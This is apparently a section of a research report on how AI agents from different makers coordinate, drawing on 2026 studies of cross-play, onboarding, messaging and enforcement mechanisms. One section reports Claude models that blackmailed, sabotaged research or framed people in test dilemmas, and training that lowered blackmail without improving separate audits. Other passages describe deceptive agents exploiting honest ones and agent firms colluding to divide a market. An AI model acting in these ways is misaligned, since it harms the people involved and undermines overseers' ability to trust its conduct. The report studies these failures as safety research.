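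Training against varied partners is meant to raise the 4s that agents score with the other kind. If some partners use "on" for cat and others use it for dog, an agent has to find moves that work with both or learn its partner's code during the game, because it cannot do well by memorising either code. It may then score lower with its own kind. If the 10s fell to 9 and the 4s rose to 8, the average in the evenly mixed population would rise from 7 to 8.5, and the standard deviation would fall from 3 to 0.5.

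### Practising with varied partners

One method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains several agents separately through self-play and saves copies from different stages of their training. It then trains a new agent to work with all of these copies, so it practises with both skilled and unskilled partners. Other methods reward the practice partners for behaving differently from one another, or use a generative model to produce new partners.

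Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent games that Google DeepMind released in 2021, tests whether what agents learn in one group carries over to another. Researchers train agents in a game, then place them among background players they did not meet in training. The trained agents may be in the majority or the minority, and only their scores count. Guo and colleagues based their river and orchard games on two Melting Pot games, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. They note that Melting Pot was not designed to vary a game's hidden rules, so it mainly tests how agents adapt to unfamiliar partners, not to unfamiliar surroundings.

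Training with varied partners has not always prepared agents to work with unfamiliar ones. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on Overcooked V2, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The table gives averages over six kitchens, calculated here from the published scores. The second column shows results for two agents from the same training run, and the third for agents from separate runs of the same method. The last five rows are for programs written by language models.

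| Method or model | Same run | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 171 | −17 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 58 | 16 |
| Partners rewarded for being different | 19 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Self-play produced the private conventions described above. Its agents scored 171 with partners from the same run but below zero with partners from another run. Both methods that trained agents with varied partners narrowed this gap, but mainly because their agents also cooked badly with partners from their own run. A small gap therefore doesn't show by itself that agents are compatible, since they may be equally incompetent with both kinds of partner.

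These methods also require training many partners, which takes a lot of compute, and it is unclear which partners would represent the ones an agent will later meet. A hundred practice partners trained with one method may resemble each other more than they resemble another maker's agent.

Results from the card game Hanabi suggest that agents that are compatible because they share a training method may still fail with an agent from another maker. Off-belief learning, a method developed for zero-shot coordination, restricts how agents interpret their partners' earlier moves. Agents from separate runs of this method scored 23.8 out of 25 together, almost the same as copies from one run. But they scored only 5.2 with a program that follows conventions popular among human players, although two copies of that program scored 21.1 together.

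### Language models as partners

Hayler and colleagues tested whether language models can coordinate with strangers without special training. In the cat-and-dog game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the lamp on for a cat. This worked when its partner was another copy of itself, though it wrote in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the opposite code as the natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the wall.

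xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast and two other models turned the lamp on regardless of which animal they saw, so their signals carried no information. Two much smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, played correctly by removing the wall. In a further test, the researchers told agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 had previously removed the wall about 75 percent of the time, but now did so only about 5 percent of the time and otherwise left the lamp on for both animals. It acted as though copies of itself would share a code, but its signal was the same for both animals and so carried no information.

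Chirra and colleagues, some of them from the same team, got much better results with newer models and a different set-up. They gave each model two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it with copies of itself and revise it. They told the model that its program would be judged by its score with independently written programs, and warned against private conventions. Each run started afresh with differently worded instructions. The language model took no part in the games.

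As the table shows, programs from the strongest models scored only slightly lower when paired with programs from separate runs. Programs from different makers' models also worked together. In every kitchen and in Yokai, a cooperative card game, pairs of programs from different models outscored pairs of agents from separate runs of the best earlier method. Pairs combining GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, but some other pairs scored noticeably lower than programs paired with their own copies.

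Two differences probably explain most of the contrast between the studies. Hayler and colleagues used older models, which wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues found that repeated revision was essential for consistently good results. Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program against, creating a small version of a varied training population.

The objective a maker gives its agents matters more as models improve. Chirra and colleagues kept the model and the time limit the same but asked for the highest possible score between copies. Under this instruction, more capable models showed a larger gap between their scores with copies and with strangers, because they were better at exploiting private conventions. When the objective was compatibility instead, more capable models were more compatible.

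The models' success may be partly due to their training text. GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, so it probably had not memorised solutions. The researchers also designed two new kitchens. In one, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 with copies and 31 with strangers, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 66. Models from different makers learn from much of the same text, which may lead them to interpret moves in similar ways. Chirra and colleagues compare this to the common sense that people use when they cooperate with strangers.

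These results are encouraging, but they come from games in which everyone shares a score and each model had two hours to prepare. In the survival game ALEM, mixed teams had to decide as they went, and they coordinated about a third worse than same-model teams. Both studies also left the language models themselves unchanged, so they show how well models can prepare for strangers when asked to, but not how further training with varied partners would change them.

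Chirra and colleagues did train one kind of agent, a small neural network for Hanabi. It practised with copies of itself while also learning to imitate a program that GPT-6 Astra had written from a description of the human conventions. The training minimised

total loss = self-play loss + 0.2 × imitation loss

where the second term is large when the network gives a low probability to the program's move. The resulting agents scored 24.3 with their own copies, close to the best methods, and 22.0 with the convention-following program, up from 5.2 for off-belief learning. Compatibility with outsiders therefore need not cost an agent anything with its own kind. But this approach requires someone to write down the outsiders' conventions first.

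### Training each agent's character separately

Makers also train their models' general conduct, usually without other agents in mind. If each maker did this well, a group of agents might be steadier. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such training carries over to new situations. They tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 percent of the time.

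The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant passing up similar opportunities, and the rate fell only to 15 percent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for doing so, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1 percent. They achieved the same improvement with 28 times less text by training Claude to advise people facing their own dilemmas. Claude had no decision to make and no tools to use in these examples, so the training carried over to a very different situation. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act), the rate was 19 percent.

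In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although few of the stories involved anything like blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training by trial and error.

Training aimed directly at the test was less reliable, because it reduced misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas without improving scores on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A host who relied on the blackmail result would have expected the two models to be equally safe.

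Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a more cautious view from the same company. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Checking is also becoming harder, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

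*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. In this study, AI agents developed training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, public tests already existed for all ten failures, and the failures of a new mixed population may not have a test yet.

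All of this work measured single agents rather than groups, and the results of Kutasov and Lindsey come from one maker's models. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other makers' models may respond differently to the same methods. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

Their explanation for Claude's original failures is that nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This training worked well enough in chat but not when the models acted as agents. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations helped, even though the tools were useless for the tasks. By analogy, an agent whose safety training never includes other agents may behave less well among them, and adding other agents to the training might help. This is a guess, but researchers could test it in the same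 way.

The agent's name could also matter. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Hosts often assign neutral names, as in the group chats where every model was an "Agent-A" or "Agent-B", and by doing so they may unintentionally weaken the effect of training that a maker tied to its model's name.

Training agents separately could make a group more stable in two ways. An agent that rarely harms others gives them less to retaliate against, which would have helped in the simulated towns, where one crime often led to the next. An agent could also learn to keep its standards when others abandon theirs, which would reduce the interaction between model and partners. The measurements so far are more relevant to the first effect, because they count how often an agent misbehaves in a fixed scenario, not how it responds to badly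 behaved partners. Even perfect conduct by one agent would not always be enough, since in the orchard game one agent's restraint could not keep the trees alive while the others kept eating.

### Makers train separately

Joint training would address these gaps most directly, but each maker trains its own models. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that training for teamwork will nevertheless become normal, because teams of agents can try several approaches at once and finish sooner. Anthropic's research tool, which splits a question among several copies of Claude, scored 90 percent higher than a single agent on an internal test. At the time, developers mostly coordinated such teams with handwritten prompts that assigned each agent a role. Epoch AI expects training to replace these prompts, just as it made the instruction to "think step by step"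 unnecessary.

The argument is persuasive for agents from one maker, which make up nearly all of its examples. According to Chirra and colleagues, OpenAI has already used about 10,000 such agents together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the flow of fluids. Epoch AI mentions agents from different companies with competing interests only at the end, as something that makes the longer term harder to predict.

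Training copies to work together is a form of self-play, so it could even make mixed groups worse. Agents can develop shorthand and habits that only their copies understand. Chirra and colleagues' comparison of instructions is consistent with this, because the strongest models developed the largest gap when they aimed only to do well with copies.

Makers also have unequal reasons to prevent this. Suppose that 90 percent of agents in the invented cross-play table come from maker A. An agent from A then scores 9.4 on average, and one from B scores 4.6. If both makers trained with varied partners, and scores fell from 10 to 9 between agents from the same maker but rose from 4 to 8 between agents from different makers, B's agents would gain 3.5 points on average and A's would lose 0.5. The average over all pairs would fall slightly, from 8.92 to 8.82. The larger maker would have little reason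 to take part, unless its agents could train this way without scoring lower with their own copies, as the Hanabi agents did. A maker that does want varied partners can train its agents with rivals' current models, but not with the models those agents will meet next year.

Sharing a general rule would require less cooperation between makers than sharing training. Hayler and colleagues gave every agent a short instruction in its prompt to avoid arbitrary conventions, such as a signal that could just as well mean the opposite. Different models then consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game and collected their 5 points. The instruction reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. It helped much less when models wrote programs, and in some games it made agents so cautious that they missed chances to form useful conventions. The researchers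 suggest that makers could also train models to follow such a rule.

### Better conduct, smaller differences and shared failures

Training can improve a population's average conduct without making the models more alike. In the first section's invented example, four equally common models broke rules at rates of 0, 1, 4 and 5 percent, with a mean of 2.5 and a between-model variance of 4.25. If better training lowers the second model's rate from 1 to 0, the mean falls to 2.25 but the variance rises to 5.19. If every maker instead halves its model's rate, the mean falls to 1.25 and the variance to 1.06. Improving the worst models therefore helps most if a host wants a more predictable population.

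Training models on the same alignment data would not necessarily make them alike. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents about different statements of how a model should behave, then gave both identical alignment training. The two models adopted different values. Makers that share examples of good conduct but not the principles behind them could still produce agents that disagree in new situations.

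Successful common training carries the opposite risk, that models fail together. Suppose four models each mishandle an unusual request 10 percent of the time, independently of one another. All four fail at once in 1 case in 10,000. If common training then halves each model's failure rate but leaves them all with the same blind spot, they fail together in 5 percent of cases. Each model fails less often and the models no longer differ, but all four fail together 500 times as often. The formula for correlated choices in markets implies that adding more agents would not cancel out such an error.

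Agents that share a habit can easily agree on a date format or the meaning of a lamp, but may get in each other's way when they need to act differently. Hayler and colleagues describe a video of two self-driving Waymo cars at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. The cars' caution works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening. Training both cars to be more considerate would prolong the wait, and training both to be bolder could make them collide. They need a rule that gives them different roles, such as priority for the car travelling uphill.

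## Onboarding and instructing agents as they enter

A host usually cannot retrain the models that other companies' agents run on, but it can decide what those agents read and do on arrival. This onboarding changes only an agent's context, so its effects can disappear when that context is lost, whereas training changes the model itself and affects it wherever it is used.

A host can give each agent a rulebook, sometimes called a constitution, or assign it a role. It can show the agent worked examples or run practice rounds. It can also let agents talk before they act, or give them a forum for agreeing on protocols, such as who may edit which file. Role prompts and bargaining instructions had weak effects in Anthropic's trials, but some other methods have changed behaviour a great deal.

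### Onboarding one agent for one job

In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) had one AI agent prepare another for a task. The first agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. In each of 12 rounds, it changed either the second agent's prompt, its model or its scaffold, ran that agent on 20 practice cases, read the logs and feedback, and kept or undid the change. At the end it chose one version, which the researchers tested on 180 new cases.

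The task was to ask a health insurer to approve genetic sequencing for a patient. The agent had to find the patient's record on a simulated website, then either fill in a form with 37 fields or stop and report a problem. Of the 180 records, 141 contained an error that should have stopped the request, such as a sample dated before the patient's birth. The score was

S = ½ × (share of valid requests submitted without a mistake) + ½ × (share of faulty requests stopped for the right reason)

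An unprepared agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.32 and cost $0.93 per case. The best onboarded agent scored 0.50 and cost $0.03 per case, about 29 times less, but it completed only 10 of the 39 valid forms perfectly.

Some of this gain may come from choosing a suitable model rather than from onboarding itself, since the trainer could replace the model. In a run where the trainer could edit only the prompt, an agent on GPT-5.6 Luna still improved from 0.03 to 0.41, and the share of faulty requests it stopped for the right reason rose from 6 to 77 percent.

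The same onboarding procedure can produce very different agents. Arora and Liu ran it three times with the same practice cases and settings, and the resulting agents scored 0.20, 0.32 and 0.50 and submitted 2, 18 and 37 of the 39 valid forms. When the researchers tested one finished agent three times, its score varied by less than 0.02, so nearly all the variation came from the onboarding. In the two worse runs, the trainer had wasted early rounds on cheap models that did not work.

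If every maker onboarded its own agents with AutoOnboarder, this could create differences between agents that started out the same. A host could avoid this by running AutoOnboarder once and giving every agent the resulting text, but then one bad run would affect them all. AutoOnboarder prepares single agents for a job, and Arora and Liu did not test whether it helps agents work with one another.

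### How to word an onboarding text

*The Story Shapes the Agent* found that the story around a task influenced agents far more than their persona did, which offers some guidance for writing onboarding instructions. In every game, agents could read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move around. On all three models, they talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer-fault story and ran the most tests in the murder story. In the disease and murder stories, on two of the three models, agents that relied more on the story's typical action succeeded less often.

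Personas changed how agents behaved within a story, but these changes seldom carried over to other stories. A program trained to recognise ten personas from agents' behaviour in one story identified them correctly 10.4 percent of the time in a different story, barely better than guessing.

The researchers then rewrote a persona that had carried over fairly well, changing "prefers learning through conversation and discussion" to "values collaborative epistemic exchange". They measured consistency as the correlation between the persona's effects on behaviour in different stories. It fell by 95 percent, from 0.22 to 0.01. Removing concrete action words from a second persona reduced its consistency by 57 percent, from 0.86 to 0.37. The first rewrite also added a lot of academic jargon, so obscure wording may have caused part of the first persona's drop.

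Direct orders worked better, but the story still had an effect. When told to devote at least 60 percent of their actions to one type, agents took more actions of that type in eight of nine cases, but the share still differed between stories by 17 to 27 percentage points.

An onboarding text should therefore name the action the host wants. "Ask the file's owner before you edit it" is likely to carry over to a new task better than "be collaborative". Adding action words does not necessarily help, since the number of them in a persona did not reliably predict how well the persona carried over. The host should also test the text on every model it expects, because the personas that carried over best on one model were often not the best on another.

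The story pushed models from OpenAI and Meta in the same direction, so a host might align agents more by describing a shared project to all of them in the same way than by giving them all the same persona. The shared description might also give them all the same bad habit.

### Measuring whether agents become more alike

To find out whether onboarding makes a mixed population more uniform, a host can compare the between-model variance with and without it. With Y for behaviour and M for the model, as before, the ratio is

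R = Var(E[Y | M]) with onboarding / Var(E[Y | M]) without onboarding

A ratio below 1 means that the models' averages moved closer together. The host should always report the ratio with the mean rate, because agents can also become alike by all behaving badly. In the first section's invented example, four models broke rules at rates of 0, 1, 4 and 5 percent. If a briefing changed these to 6, 6, 7 and 7 percent, R would be 0.25 / 4.25, or 0.06, but the mean rate would rise from 2.5 to 6.5 percent.

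Averages also differ by chance, even between identical models. If each average comes from n runs and the runs have variance w, chance adds about w/n to the between-model variance. The host should subtract this amount from both variances before dividing.

### Talk before play

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) provides data for such a comparison. Each of six models played a public goods game in groups of five copies of itself. Every agent had 20 tokens per round, and the pool grew by 60 percent. Agents counted as cooperating if they contributed anything. The table gives averages over the six models and variance ratios calculated for this report from the published results.

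| Messages allowed | Agents cooperating | R for cooperating | Tokens contributed | R for tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 1 | 5.9 | 1 |
| Public | 92% | 0.14 | 14.5 | 1.25 |
| Private | 70% | 0.63 | 9.5 | 1.60 |
| Public and private | 92% | 0.10 | 14.7 | 1.45 |

Public messages made the models much more alike in whether they contributed but slightly less alike in how many tokens they gave. Cooperation rates for most models came close to 100 percent, which left little room for differences. The amounts could still diverge, with Claude's average contribution rising from 10 to 20 tokens and Qwen's from 0 to about 5. But the spread in contributions relative to the mean fell by more than half, so by that measure the models became more alike in how much they gave. A host should choose its measure before the trial and avoid one on which most agents will reach the maximum.

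Private messages helped less, and Gemini's agents cooperated less when there were private messages than when there were no messages. Each result comes from only five runs, and Seyedin and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, so readers cannot correct these ratios for chance.

Exchanging messages can also make individual agents steadier. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of copies of four small open models played ten-round games, with or without exchanging one sentence before each move. Agents changed their action between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them. The models also became more alike in how often they switched. The published figures imply a ratio between 0.03 and 0.28, before any correction for chance.

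Agents that switch often can still be predictable. Without messages, most agents on Qwen and Granite, IBM's model, switched in every round, which is easy to forecast. Messages made these agents more likely to settle on the action that gave both players a good outcome. But in 5 of the 96 combinations of model, game and story, messages made agents switch more.

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had groups of four agents, one each from Mistral, Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek, play a stag hunt. In this game, each player chooses to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise the stag hunters get nothing and the hare hunters get 3. The cooperation rate was zero without communication, but rose to 96.7 percent when each agent could first broadcast a single word. In the successful rounds, 73 percent of the words were "stag".

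This greatly improved the result but not its predictability, since the variance of a single choice rose from 0 to 0.03 (0.967 × 0.033). In groups of two pairs of related models, the cooperation rate also rose, from 52.2 to 100 percent, but the variance fell from 0.25 to 0.

Agreement is easy in a stag hunt because nobody gains by breaking it. Madmoun and Lahlou also tried the one-word channel in a game where agents could gain by contributing less than others and could pay to punish one another. Contributions rose from 48 to 71 percent of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. The researchers attribute the loss to agents exploiting and punishing others that had signalled goodwill.

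Communication can widen the gap in earnings between honest and dishonest agents. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) gave copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B different personas. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, one deceptive agent played with three benevolent ones. The deceptive agent earned 3.8 points per round without messages and 7.1 with them, while each benevolent agent earned 2.1 without messages and 1.4 with them.

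In a two-player game where agents could retaliate against a partner that had cheated, messaging gave honest agents an advantage. A host that lets agents message each other therefore also needs to let them refuse to deal with those that break their word. Tirapongprasert and colleagues assigned the agents' dispositions through prompts, and differences between makers' models may be less extreme.

### Practice rounds and rulebooks

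Lessons from practice games can make agents perform worse and less predictably. Madmoun and Lahlou had mixed groups of four play three short games before the contribution game with punishment. After each short game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a lesson of two or three sentences, which every agent received in its prompt. Prepared groups earned an average of 154 tokens per agent, compared with 212 for the others. The standard deviation of earnings rose from 22.7 to 40.1, roughly tripling the variance.

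The harm came from the lessons rather than the practice games. Keeping the games but replacing the lessons with neutral advice, such as "consider the options carefully", raised average earnings to 251 tokens. Two of the practice games were three-round prisoner's dilemmas, where betrayal earns more, and the lessons included this point. Many agents then assumed that cooperation would also fail in the longer game, where they could punish cheats. A host that summarises past trouble for newcomers could likewise lead them to apply lessons where they don't hold.

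Written rules against collusion had little effect in Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues' *Institutional AI* (2026). Two agents acted as firms, each deciding how much of two products to make. Such firms can collude by each taking over the market for one product. The researchers rated this collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. The average was 3.10 without the rules and 3.02 when both agents' prompts included them.

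The rulebook may also have made the pairs less alike. The variance between the six pairs, calculated from the published averages, rose from 0.07 to 0.19, a ratio of 2.75. Average collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok 4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. However, each average comes from only 15 runs, so chance should produce a variance of about 0.07 even if the pairs were identical. The pairs may therefore not have differed at all without the rulebook, and if so, the ratio means little. The differences with the rulebook are harder to attribute to chance.

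No published trial appears to have given live mixed groups a common briefing, or a chance to talk, and compared how much the models in them differ with and without it. Among the closest studies, Madmoun and Lahlou's practice experiment reports the overall spread of earnings but not the spread between models. Seyedin and colleagues also ran mixed groups, but always let them send messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave mixed pairs a rulebook but rated each market as a whole, so their results do not show what each model did.

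A suitable trial would randomly assign mixed groups to receive the briefing or not, and record each agent's conduct separately. It should also test several independently written briefings, because AutoOnboarder's results varied so much that the effect of one briefing might not reflect the effect of onboarding in general.

### Rules built into the environment

A host can also change what happens when agents act, instead of preparing them beforehand. In another condition of the market experiment, software monitored the firms' output, warned them, and fined them if they appeared to divide the market. Average collusion fell to 1.82, and the share of severe cases fell from 50 percent with no rules to 6 percent. Collusion fell for all six pairs. The firms also received regular notices about their status, so part of the effect may come from these reminders rather than the fines. In CoordX World,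 by contrast, punishment after the fact did not stop the main offender.

Seyedin and colleagues similarly credit a manager who could punish agents with raising cooperation among Grok's agents from 16 to 100 percent. But the groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and messages alone had raised Grok's cooperation to 95 percent. The manager's effect is clearer in mixed groups that could exchange messages with or without a manager. Cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower without a manager in the five mixtures that included Qwen, but only half a point lower in the one that didn't. Enforcement seems to have mattered mainly because of Qwen, though each mixture without a manager had only two runs.

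*CoopEval* is the broadest comparison of built-in rules. Tewolde and colleagues tested five models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, in every possible combination of players. They used four games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, and compared four mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember recent rounds.
- Under reputation, partners change, but each agent sees its new partner's record.
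- Under mediation, agents can hand their decision to a third party, whose plan is public and can depend on who else has done so.
- Under contracts, agents agree on payments that depend on how each of them acts.

A contract can remove the incentive to defect. Suppose two agents earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner nothing. If they agree that a lone defector must give its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 instead of 3. Each agent then earns 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

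In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players if repeated interactions are likely enough to continue and reputation records go back far enough. The table shows what agents earned in practice, on a scale where 0 is what they earn if all defect and 1 is what they earn if all cooperate. An agent can earn more than 1 if others pay it. The last column gives the variance ratio for the models' average earnings, again calculated for this report.

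| Mechanism | Average earnings | Lowest and highest model | R for earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 to 0.14 | 1 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.87 | 5.8 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 to 1.14 | 6.9 |

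Contracts and mediation produced the highest average earnings but also the largest differences between models. GPT-4o often failed to use the mediator even when that was clearly its best choice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts, and less cooperative models could profit from this. Repetition produced lower average earnings but brought the models' earnings closer together. A host that cares most about total welfare might therefore choose contracts, while one that wants similar results for every maker's users might prefer repetition.

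These ratios are rough because some of the averages are very uncertain, such as 0.56 ± 0.29 for Claude under contracts, and because the variance with no mechanism is small and mostly due to GPT-4o. The ratios also measure what agents earned, which can differ even when agents act alike.

Reputation had the worst results, perhaps because it gave agents more to interpret. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and seeing more of the partner's history made the problem worse.

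The mix of models also affected the outcome. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switched to whichever models earned more. Average earnings rose to at least 0.99 with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 0.02 with no mechanism. Competition between makers could favour cooperative agents if the rules are suitable. But a briefing that asks agents to give up earnings would lose its influence as users moved to agents that ignored it.

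Under mediation and contracts, all the agents also voted on which protocol to adopt. Each agent proposed a mediator or contract, and the most popular proposal took effect, although agents could still decline to use the mediator or sign the contract. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70 to 90 percent of the time. Some models wrote poor proposals, but one good proposal was often enough. A host might therefore not need every maker's agent to be good at designing rules, as long as the others can recognise a good proposal and the software enforces it.
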